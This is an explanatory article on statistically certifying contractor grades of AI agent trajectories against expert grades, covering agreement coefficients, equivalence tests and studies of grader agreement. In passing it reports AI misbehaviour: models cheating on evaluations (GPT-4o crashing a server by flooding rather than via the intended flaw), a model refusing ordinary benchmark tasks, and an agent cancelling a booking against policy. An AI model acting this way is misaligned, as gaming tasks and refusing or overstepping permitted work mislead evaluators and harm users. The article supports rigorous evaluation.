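# Certifying that contractor grades of AI agent trajectories match an expert standard

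## What would it mean to certify contractor grades?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action. Evaluators measure what an agent can do by setting it tasks and counting how many of its attempts succeed. Software can grade the attempts cheaply but makes mistakes that matter, and experts cannot read every attempt. An evaluator can instead pay contractors, who lack specialist knowledge of the tasks, to grade every attempt, and ask experts to grade a small random sample of the same attempts. Certifying the contractor grades means using that sample to show, allowing for chance, that the grades are good enough for a stated use.

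Graders work from the trajectory, also called the transcript, which is the full record of one agent's attempt at one task, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. These records are long. In October 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a review of 6,390 trajectories from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Most trajectories had between 100 and 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words.

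Reading trajectories of that length is slow. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on AI judges, spent about 20 minutes per trajectory on a customer-service benchmark and about 30 on a coding benchmark, reviewing errors that an AI judge had already flagged. At that pace, one expert would need roughly 670 to 1,000 hours to read 2,000 trajectories, and having two experts read each one would double the total. Having two experts read a random tenth of the trajectories would take roughly 130 to 200 hours, which an evaluator might be able to afford.

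### Why automatic scores are not enough

Most agent benchmarks use a program to score the agent, for example by checking whether it submitted the right secret string or whether its code passes a set of tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects cases in which such scores were too high and others in which they were too low.

UK AISI's review contains an example of the second kind of error. One of the nine models repeatedly submitted variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" as its answer, and in at least 30% of its attempts it did not engage with the task. The scoring program counted those attempts as failures. Anyone who opened one of the transcripts would have seen the problem within a minute, but it was not visible in the headline success rate. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could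 solve the tasks it had refused. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed on that coding benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions.

Scores come out too high when agents cheat. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old evaluation logs for attempts that exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how its designers had implemented it. One CAISI benchmark asks agents to attack a server through a specific known software flaw. On a task where the attack should have sent the server into an infinite loop, GPT-4o ignored the flaw and sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The scoring program checked only that the server was down, so the attempt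 passed. Such successes made up at least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark. On two others, the types of successful cheating that Hamin and Edelman counted each made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the logs. An AI tool searched the logs and people confirmed every reported case, but the tool may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

Rates that low can be ignored for some agents, but for others the result depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated the length of software task, in human working hours, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model the institute had tested for this behaviour had attempted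 to cheat, and that institute staff review transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

### Contractors, experts and the gold set

A contractor grade is the pass or fail verdict that a paid, non-expert grader gives a trajectory. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that specialised topics often call for domain experts, while evaluators can recruit general annotators through crowdsourcing platforms. Contractors and METR employees reviewed by hand 2,690 of the 10,919 agent transcripts in METR's *MALT* dataset (2025), and METR estimated that about 6% of the labels on the rest were wrong. Those labels mark behaviours such as cheating, so the error rate does not apply to pass or fail verdicts.

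The truth is hard to establish, which makes it a difficult standard to compare contractors with. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The automatic grader's pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. That adjustment was large, because when the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only about 68% of them.

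So it is safer to define the expert standard as the verdict experts would reach by a stated procedure. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary work by coding agents, two experts judged each trajectory independently, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Under the protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that face false accusations of error, disagreements go to a third expert, who sees the reasons the other two gave. These procedures could settle the same dispute in opposite ways. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows that the rules experts apply matter at least as much. An evaluator who certifies contractors "against experts" therefore has to write down both the procedure and the rules.

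The trajectories that carry both a contractor grade and an expert-standard grade form the gold set. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, built a gold set of about the size considered here. It drew 313 of 3,042 trajectories at random within groups defined by model, instructions and scenario, and a human expert settled the disputed labels. The study used an AI system in place of contractors, and that system labelled individual steps, so its accuracy is no guide to contractors'. The same design can still be used with contractors, and its most important feature is the random draw. If experts grade only the trajectories that look suspicious, they may find many errors, but nobody can work out from those grades alone how common errors are in the rest.

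### An example with 2,000 trajectories

In a hypothetical example, an agent produced 2,000 trajectories. Contractors graded all of them and passed 920, or 46%. Experts then graded a random 200 of the same trajectories without seeing the contractors' verdicts.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors pass | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Contractors fail | 8 | 102 | 110 |
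| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The evaluator wants to know the pass rate, the share of trajectories that the expert standard would pass. (Some evaluators use the same phrase for the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in several attempts, which is usually higher.) On the gold set, the experts passed 80 of 200 trajectories, or 40%, and the contractors passed 90, or 45%. The contractors' rate is close to the 46% they passed overall, as expected, since the gold set is a random sample.

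Contractors can fail a trajectory that the expert passes or pass one that the expert fails, and each error has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of expert-passed trajectories that contractors also pass, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Specificity is the share of expert-failed trajectories that contractors also fail, here 102 of 120, or 85%. Contractors wrongly pass 18 trajectories and wrongly fail only 8, partly because more of the trajectories are failures. As a result, they pass 90 trajectories in total, while the expert passes 80.

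The 40% is itself only an estimate, since a different random 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one such sample to another. For a share $p$ found in a random sample of $n$ trajectories it is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual approximation takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 33% to 47%.

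The contractors' 46% lies inside that range, but this doesn't prove that the two groups of graders match. With only 200 grades, the range is so wide that it would also have included a contractor figure of 34%. An interval of this kind also doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. METR's 95% interval around the 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, but the other rule about cheating produced an estimate of 270 hours. The interval accounted only for variation in the data under one grading rule.

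### Three claims behind "the grades match"

An evaluator who reports that contractor grades match the expert standard may mean that contractors give each trajectory the same *verdict* the experts would. In the example, they do so on 174 of the 200 trajectories, or 87%. Two graders would agree on some trajectories by chance, so statisticians prefer measures that subtract chance agreement. Verdicts need to match in this sense when people use them individually, for example to study the successful attempts more closely or to tell a developer which tasks its agent failed. Of the 90 trajectories that contractors passed, the experts failed 18, so a colleague who picks a "successful" transcript has about a one in five chance of picking a failure, even though the overall disagreement rate is only 13%.

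A weaker claim is that the *pass rates* match, meaning that contractors pass the same share of trajectories as the experts, but not necessarily the same ones. If every verdict matches, so do the pass rates, but pass rates can also match because mistakes cancel. Suppose the experts still passed 80 of the 200 trajectories, but the 26 disagreements had split evenly, with 13 wrongly passed and 13 wrongly failed. The contractors would also have passed exactly 80, despite still getting 26 trajectories wrong. In the actual table the mistakes do not cancel, and the contractors' pass rate on the gold set is 5 points too high.

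An evaluator who wants to publish the contractors' 46% unadjusted needs the contractor and expert pass rates to match to within a tolerable margin. Buying more contractor grades does not help. With 2,000 of them, the standard error is only 1.1 points, and the same formula gives an interval of 44% to 48%, but that interval is for the share of trajectories that contractors would pass. If they keep making the same kinds of mistakes, ten times as many grades would only narrow the interval around the wrong pass rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that treating machine predictions as ground truth can produce narrow intervals centred on the wrong quantity.

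The remaining claim is that the *corrected pass rate*, the number the evaluator finally reports, has a valid confidence interval. The evaluator uses the gold set to correct the contractors' total, and the resulting 95% interval contains the experts' pass rate in 95% of repeated samples. This can be true even when neither the verdicts nor the pass rates match. Because the experts grade a random sample, the contractors' average error on the gold set estimates their average error across all 2,000 trajectories. The evaluator can include the standard error of that estimate in the final interval.

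If contractors tossed a coin for every trajectory, they would agree with the experts about half the time and pass about half the trajectories, against the experts' 40%, so both kinds of match would fail. The corrected interval would still be valid, because its validity comes from the random gold set. But the contractors' wages would be wasted, because coin tosses carry no information about the trajectories. The interval could be no narrower than the one from the 200 expert grades alone, and with the simplest correction it would be wider. Better contractors would make it narrower.

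Statisticians developed much of the recent theory for machine predictions. Song and colleagues state that the correction keeps inferences valid whatever the quality of the predictions, and *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in companies, relies on the same property for AI judges. The property also holds for contractor grades, because it depends on how the evaluator draws and uses the gold set, not on who or what supplied the grades being corrected. Neither work is evidence about how accurate contractors are.

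It comes with two conditions. The contractors must grade the gold trajectories just as they grade the others, which is easiest to ensure if they do not know which ones the experts will read. The evaluator must also keep the experts' verdicts on the gold set from them. Song and colleagues show that when researchers train a machine predictor on the same data they later use to correct it, its errors look smaller than they are and the intervals come out too narrow. An evaluator who trains contractors on the gold trajectories and then measures their accuracy on those same trajectories risks the same problem.

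A valid corrected pass rate is enough to support a capability claim about the agent as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the 920 passed trajectories were wrongly passed. Anyone who wants to rely on a single contractor verdict still needs evidence that the verdicts match the expert standard, and 87% raw agreement summarizes that evidence poorly.

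## Which agreement statistics can support a certificate?

Much of the 87% agreement in the example could be due to chance. Contractors passed 45% of the gold set and experts passed 40%. If contractors had assigned the same number of passes at random, both groups would have passed a given trajectory 18% of the time (0.45 × 0.40) and failed it 33% of the time (0.55 × 0.60). They would therefore have agreed 51% of the time.

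Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. If $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.87 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.73.$$

Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but they acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

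Krippendorff's alpha compares how much graders disagree, $D_o$, with how much they would disagree by chance, $D_e$. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. Alpha allows more than two graders and missing grades, which helps when many contractors each grade part of the set. For two graders and pass or fail verdicts, $D_e$ is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two pass rates (here 0.425). Alpha also includes a small-sample adjustment, which AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* describes as almost insignificant with ten or so items or more.

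Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

$$AC1 = \frac{p_a - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

On the example, alpha is 0.73 and AC1 is 0.75. All three coefficients nearly coincide because the pass rates are not far from 50%.

### When passes or failures are rare

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent cheats, and experts find cheating in 2% of trajectories. A contractor who never reports cheating will agree with the experts 98% of the time. Chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is zero, which is the right score for grades that don't help detect cheating, but AC1 is 0.98.

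Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to the term $\gamma$, the probability that two independent graders with the same pass rate would *disagree*. As verdicts become more lopsided, that probability shrinks and AC1 rises. In their worst case, two raters each rate 90% of items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement those rates allow. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

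Kappa's critics point out that it can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything, a "paradox" described in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017). The same thing could happen if the contractors in the example graded a weaker agent. If experts passed only 5% of its trajectories, and contractors kept their sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 85%, raw agreement would fall only from 87% to 85%, but kappa would fall from 0.73 to 0.33. AC1 would rise to 0.81.

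Gwet defends AC1 by arguing that graders guess only on some items, whereas kappa's chance term treats every verdict as a potential guess. AC1 also stays closer to raw agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one personality disorder. The lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757.

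For a certificate, though, the fall in kappa is informative, because about three quarters of the contractors' passes would be wrong on the weaker agent, compared with one in five in the original example. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, omits kappa because its validation sets are skewed, and uses raw agreement, AC1 and a measure called PABAK instead. With two categories, PABAK equals $2p_a - 1$, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement. The contractor who never reports cheating would score 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96 on these three measures.

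An evaluator can report AC1 beside kappa, but shouldn't replace kappa with AC1 and keep the verbal labels from the Landis and Koch scale. Landis and Koch developed the scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls its use for AC1 inappropriate.

### Errors that point one way

None of these coefficients shows whether the contractors' mistakes cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose experts pass 80 of 200 trajectories and contractors disagree with them on 20, so agreement is 90%. If all 20 disagreements are wrongful passes, the contractors' pass rate is 10 points too high and kappa is 0.80. If 10 are wrongful passes and 10 are wrongful fails, the contractors' pass rate matches the experts', but kappa is slightly lower, at 0.79.

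| | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Error in pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 87% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +5 points |
| Same contractors, weaker agent | 85% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.81 | +14 points |
| Never reports a 2% behaviour | 98% | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −2 points |
| 20 errors in 200, all one way | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +10 points |
| 20 errors in 200, evenly split | 90% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0 points |

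(In the third row, "pass rate" means the share of trajectories reported as cheating.)

Agreement limits the error in the pass rate. If contractors wrongly pass $b$ trajectories and wrongly fail $c$ in a gold set of $n$, the disagreement rate is $(b+c)/n$. The error in the pass rate is $(b-c)/n$, which cannot exceed the disagreement rate in absolute value. So 87% agreement guarantees only that the contractor and expert pass rates on the gold set are within 13 points of each other. At 98% agreement they are within 2 points, which is close enough for a pass rate near 50% but useless for measuring a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time.

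Sensitivity and specificity show where the error comes from. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the measured rate as a function of the true rate $x$. With the contractors' figures it is

$$0.90\,x + 0.15\,(1 - x) = 0.15 + 0.75\,x.$$

An agent with a true pass rate of 40% appears to have 45%, and one with 5% appears to have about 19%. At 60%, the errors cancel. The slope of apparent against true pass rate is 0.75, which is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Differences between agents shrink by the same factor, so two agents whose true pass rates are 20 points apart appear 15 points apart.

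Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges, human or AI, by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and gives the same ranking. In one of their cases, two judges checked 1,000 responses for rule violations, and 8.3% of the responses were real violations. Judge B was more accurate, at 90% against 85%, but Judge A would separate models better because it had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

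That is a good argument for using J to choose a grader for comparing models, but not for using it to certify an unadjusted rate. The counts in that case give a violation rate of 19.6% under Judge A and 11.6% under Judge B, so the judge with the better J was much further from the true rate. An evaluator who plans to publish the contractors' unadjusted pass rate has to test the error in that rate directly.

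### Testing for equivalence

Evaluators commonly test whether the two pass rates differ and report a match if the difference isn't significant. But the difference can be non-significant just because the gold set is small. If experts had graded only 50 trajectories, with the same 5-point gap and disagreement rate, the 95% interval for the gap would have run from about −5 to +15 points. That interval includes zero, so the contractors would have passed. This rule therefore makes it easier for contractors to pass when the evaluator pays for fewer expert grades. A very large gold set causes the opposite problem, since with 30,000 expert grades a half-point gap would be significant even though it is too small to matter.

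An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is too large and asks the data to rule that out. The evaluator first fixes a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest gap that would be harmless for the intended use. The next step is to estimate the gap $\hat d$ and its standard error. Because both groups graded the same trajectories, the standard error depends on the disagreements:

$$\hat d = \frac{18 - 8}{200} = 0.05, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{(18+8)/200 - 0.05^2}{200}} \approx 0.025.$$

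The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level each. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the same pair of tests for checking AI-generated answers against human ones. Contractors pass only if both of these hold:

$$\frac{\hat d + \varepsilon}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\hat d - \varepsilon}{SE} < -1.645.$$

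The first condition rules out contractors who are too strict by $\varepsilon$ or more, and the second rules out contractors who are too generous by that much. Passing both is the same as having the whole 90% interval for the gap inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.)

In the example, the 90% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. With a 10-point margin, the second statistic is about −2.0 and the contractors pass. With a 5-point margin, it is zero and they fail, despite a kappa of 0.73. More expert grades would probably not help them pass. If the true gap is 5 points, a larger gold set would only give a more precise estimate of a gap that equals the margin.

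The evaluator has to fix the margin before anyone sees the data, because someone who has already seen a range of "1 to 9 points" can choose a margin of 10 to make the grades pass. The margin should come from the decision that the grades will inform. For example, someone who needs to tell apart two agents that may differ by 10 points can't allow a 10-point error in either. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) provides a good example. People rated 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality, and none of eight comparisons differed significantly from 3. The study doesn't count this as evidence of equality, so it also reports an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 set in advance, which all eight comparisons passed.

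Sometimes only one direction of error matters, as when the claim is that an agent is *not* capable of something dangerous. Strict contractors make that claim too easy to support, while generous ones only make it harder. The evaluator can then run just the first of the two tests, whose null hypothesis is that contractors are too strict by at least the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The contractors in the example pass it easily with a 5-point margin, because the lower end of their interval is above zero.

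The quantity being tested also matters. He et al. applied two one-sided tests to Krippendorff's alpha to assess whether agreement within a group of human annotators changed when an AI model replaced one of them. They based the equivalence margin on the variation among the humans. The test established equivalence on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on a set of fact-checking labels (p = 0.155). Establishing equivalence in this way supports a claim about consistency within the group, but does not show whether the model's labels are too high or too low overall.

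### Separate bounds for sensitivity and specificity

If people will use individual verdicts, or if the evaluator wants some protection when the mix of passes and failures changes, it makes sense to certify agreement separately on the trajectories the expert passes and on those the expert fails. The evaluator sets a minimum agreement rate for each group and requires the lower confidence bound, rather than the estimate, to exceed it.

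Contractors passed 72 of the 80 trajectories that experts passed and failed 102 of the 120 that experts failed. The exact binomial method gives one-sided 95% lower bounds of about 83% for sensitivity and about 79% for specificity. If both bounds must be at least 80%, the contractors miss the specificity requirement, even though their estimated specificity is 85%. Requiring both bounds to meet their minimums needs no adjustment for running two tests, because a contractor pool whose true sensitivity or specificity is too low has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that measure.

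Each bound depends on the number of gold trajectories of the relevant kind. In a random gold set of 200, a behaviour with a true rate of 2% will appear in about four. Even if contractors catch all four, the lower bound on their sensitivity is only 47%. A kappa or accuracy figure computed from all 200 trajectories would hide this uncertainty.

### The alternative annotator test

Experts disagree with one another too, so it may seem unfair to hold contractors to a fixed minimum. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, compares a candidate with individual human graders instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for AI judges. The same arithmetic works if the candidate is the contractor grade and the human panel consists of experts:

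1. At least three experts grade the same random sample. The t-test in the third step needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues advise 50 to 100.
2. The evaluator sets one expert aside and, on each item, counts how many of the remaining experts agree with the contractor and how many agree with the excluded expert. Whoever matches more of them wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
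3. A paired t-test asks whether the contractor's share of wins is greater than the excluded expert's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the candidate. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human panel is expert, 0.15 when it is skilled and 0.1 when it consists of crowd workers.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every expert, corrects for running several tests, and passes the candidate if it beats at least half of the experts.

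A pass shows that, given the allowance, the candidate represents the panel about as well as one more member would. The allowance for expert panels is large, at 0.2. Suppose three experts always agreed with each other on the 200 gold trajectories, and contractors matched them on 87%. Each excluded expert would win or tie on every item and the contractors on 87%, a difference of 0.13. With 200 items, that is significantly less than 0.2, so the contractors would beat all three experts and pass the test. They would pass even if all 26 of their errors came from passing trajectories that the experts had failed, which would make the contractors' pass rate 13 points too high.

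Rare labels also cause trouble here. Calderon and colleagues point out that on one set of ratings, where 89% of the majority labels were the top score, an AI judge that always gave the top score would pass because of ties. They propose weighting items so that every label counts equally. Anyone evaluating rare behaviours should always apply this correction.

Three expert readings per trajectory are expensive, and Calderon and colleagues offer a version that needs only one expert. It tests whether the candidate matches the expert better than other non-experts do, again with an allowance. This is a weak test for contractors because the comparison group would be people like them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that weak comparators can make a candidate look good and that their procedure cannot fully prevent this.

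The test also needs every annotator to grade a fair number of items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs, which left the individual tests too weak to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, regardless of which annotators supplied them, replaces one with the candidate's label, and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. Repeating this over many random resamples gives a non-inferiority test of whether the replacement lowers agreement by more than a set margin. By default, the margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth.

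In simulations with four possible labels and a candidate more accurate than the humans, the candidate passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Pass/fail labels need more items. The simulated graders were noisy annotators that could represent humans or AI, so these results carry over to contractors better than the tests on real data, which all concerned AI judges. In those tests, the judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset.

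The margin grows with human disagreement, so a candidate that answers at random can pass when the humans barely agree. Omar and colleagues saw this only when alpha among the humans was below 0.1, and they advise against running the test when alpha is below 0.2. They also note that a pass shows the candidate can replace a human but doesn't show that the human labels carry a useful signal.

### High agreement about the wrong thing

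A more basic objection is that agreement with human graders is limited evidence of validity, and only as good as the human grades. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) distinguishes validity, which is whether scores reflect what one meant to measure, from reliability, which is consistency across repeated measurements. The paper is about AI judges, and it argues that human judgments of AI-written text often rest on vague criteria that annotators interpret differently.

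Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 AI models with human annotators on 20 datasets. On graded ratings, the models tracked non-experts' ratings more closely than experts' ratings. They suggest this may be because non-experts and models both rely on surface features, but they call this explanation speculative.

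Contractors and experts can make the same mistake when they grade agent trajectories. On one CAISI task, GPT-4o brought a server down by flooding it with random data. If the rubric's only criterion had been that the server stopped responding, every careful grader would have passed the run. Kappa could be 1 and the equivalence test would pass at any margin, but the benchmark would still count cheating as skill. No statistic computed from the two sets of verdicts can reveal an error they share, so finding one requires outside evidence, such as running the agent's attack against a server without the flaw the task was meant to test.

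This objection refutes the idea that high agreement makes grades valid, but it is a much weaker objection to using agreement to find faults. He and colleagues describe using patterns of disagreement to locate ambiguous guidelines and biased annotators, and Calderon and colleagues list unclear guidelines and unsuitable annotators among the causes of low agreement. The evaluator in the example could sort the 26 disagreements by task and by contractor. If ten of the 18 wrongful passes came from one task, its rubric would probably need rewriting, whereas a rubric problem would be less likely if the ten came from one contractor across many tasks.

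Such breakdowns rest on few trajectories. A contractor who got three of ten gold trajectories wrong has an estimated error rate of 30%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. That is enough to justify reading more of the contractor's work, but hardly enough to justify dismissal. It also helps to compare the experts' verdicts with each other before adjudication, because if two experts disagree on a task as often as contractors and experts do, better contractors will not fix the disagreement. Once the evaluator has rewritten a rubric or retrained a contractor in response to the gold set, the old agreement figures no longer describe the grading, and certification needs fresh expert grades.

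## How much do graders of agent trajectories agree?

People who independently grade the same trajectory usually agree on whether the agent succeeded. They agree less often on whether it followed a policy, and less often still on what caused a failure.

### Did the agent succeed?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students judge 931 trajectories of agents that operate phone apps. Two to four students judged each trajectory, and pairs of students gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time on average. In the final labels, 53% of the trajectories passed, so chance would have produced about 50% agreement. Correcting for chance gives an agreement of about 0.77.

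Results were similar on desktop computers. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students in AI marked whether each trajectory met every requirement of its task. A second student independently graded 30% of the trajectories from three of the agents. The pairs agreed on 89.2%, 97.7% and 98.6% of verdicts for the three agents, with kappas of 0.77, 0.88 and 0.86. The two highest percentages came from agents that rarely succeeded, where chance alone would produce about 81% and 90% agreement. For each agent, when one student passed a trajectory, the other also passed it roughly 85% to 89% of the time.

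Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found less agreement, even though they had prepared their graders carefully. Their six graduate students tried out the software before grading and wrote down a reason for every verdict. Three of them graded each of 1,128 trajectories from websites, phones and desktop computers, and any two agreed 83.3% of the time. They also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, but the standard formula cannot give more than about 0.67 when one in six pairs of verdicts disagrees, so the 83.3% is the safer figure.

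### From outcome to cause

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave graders the harder task of diagnosing trajectories that had already failed. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science named the role responsible (many of these agents divide work between roles, such as a planner and an executor) and the step at fault. The paper defined that step as the earliest one to introduce a decisive error that the agent never repaired. Pairs of students agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. They chose steps within five of each other only 50.3% of the time, and more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time.

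The benchmark's trajectories averaged 156 steps, so two students would almost never pick the same step by chance. The 40% agreement rate therefore means that the students were often following the same evidence, but a second reader would still usually blame a different step. More training might help, although these students had already practised on 100 trajectories using a written definition.

Comparisons between studies are rough because the graders and the trajectories both differ. Two studies avoid much of this problem because their graders answered several questions about similar material. In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), trajectories were cut off at a risky moment and an AI model produced the next thought and action. Three people then judged whether the action was safe, what type of action it was, or whether the model's reasoning had recognised the risk. In *When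 Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), the same two people answered three questions about the same 120 customer-service trajectories.

| Question | Graders | Sample | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the phone task succeed? | Wang and colleagues: 9 students | 931 trajectories | 88.4% | about 0.77 |
| Did the agent complete the whole computer task? | Hu and colleagues: 10 students | 30% of three agents' trajectories | 89.2% to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
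| Did the computer task succeed? | Sun and colleagues: 6 students | 1,128 trajectories | 83.3% | about 0.66 |
| Is the next action safe? | Shang and colleagues: 3 people per item | 84 items | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Which of six types is the action? | same study | 77 items | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| How far did the reasoning recognise the risk? | same study | 82 items | 63.8% | 0.51 |
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | Im: 2 people | 120 trajectories | 84.2% | 0.69 |
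| Was it right to change the data, or not to? | same study | 120 trajectories | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Did the agent follow the policy? | same study, first round | 120 trajectories | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Which role caused the failure? | Zhang and colleagues: 22 students | 310 pairs of labels | 66.1% | not reported |
| Which step caused it? | same study | 310 pairs of labels | 40.3% | not reported |

(The chance-corrected figures are kappas or alphas. Those marked "about" follow from the raw agreement and the final pass rate.)

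Raw agreement falls partly because some questions have more possible answers. Two people choosing among six types of action have more ways to differ than two people choosing between safe and unsafe. After correction for chance, agreement on those two questions is nearly the same, at 0.73 and 0.76. Agreement on recognising risk is still lower after the correction. The fall in Im's study also remains after correction, and all three questions there took a yes or no answer.

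A likely reason is that a grader can often check success against the final state of the files or database. Im points out that a verdict on policy also requires interpreting a document and working out what the agent should have done instead. An evaluator who defines a pass as "completed the task and followed the policy" therefore includes the less reliable verdict in the pass rate. Collecting the two verdicts separately is better because disagreement about policy then doesn't hide agreement about success.

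### The tau2-bench study in full

Im's study also shows that a grader can be very consistent and still be wrong. In tau2-bench, an agent answers airline and retail customers and can change their records, subject to a written policy. Im ran each of two agent models on 90 tasks, three times per task under each of four arrangements of safeguards, producing 2,160 trajectories ("episodes" in the study). The benchmark's scoring program compared the final database with the correct one. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded each trajectory pass or fail from the conversation and the agent's tool calls, without seeing the correct answer or the policy.

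In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The scoring program failed the episode, but the AI judge passed it.

Im and a colleague graded 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts, to find out which of those verdicts were right. At first they agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met to clarify the criterion, following a procedure fixed beforehand, and decided that an episode complied if its final state did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. After that, they independently graded all 120 episodes again.

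Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306. Both graders now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to about 63%. The meeting made them both more lenient but did little to help them identify the same violations. Gwet's AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595 over the same two rounds, so someone who saw only AC1 would have concluded that the meeting had worked.

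These figures probably understate agreement on ordinary episodes, because Im chose the 120 episodes partly based on how the automatic scorers disagreed. Im then used weights to estimate results for all 2,160. The two graders settled their remaining 80 disagreements by discussing the evidence. Leaving out those 80 labels did not change the main findings about task correctness.

The AI judge read each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. On task correctness, however, it wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. The human labels imply that the agents handled about 57% of requests correctly and 43% incorrectly, so the judge passed about 92% of the episodes it should have failed and would have reported a pass rate of about 95%. Its sensitivity was about 97% and its specificity about 8%, giving a Youden's J of 0.04. The judge agreed with the human labels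 58.4% of the time, while a rule that passed every episode would have agreed 56.8% of the time.

Having the same contractors grade some trajectories twice would reveal careless or erratic grading, but not a mistake they make every time.

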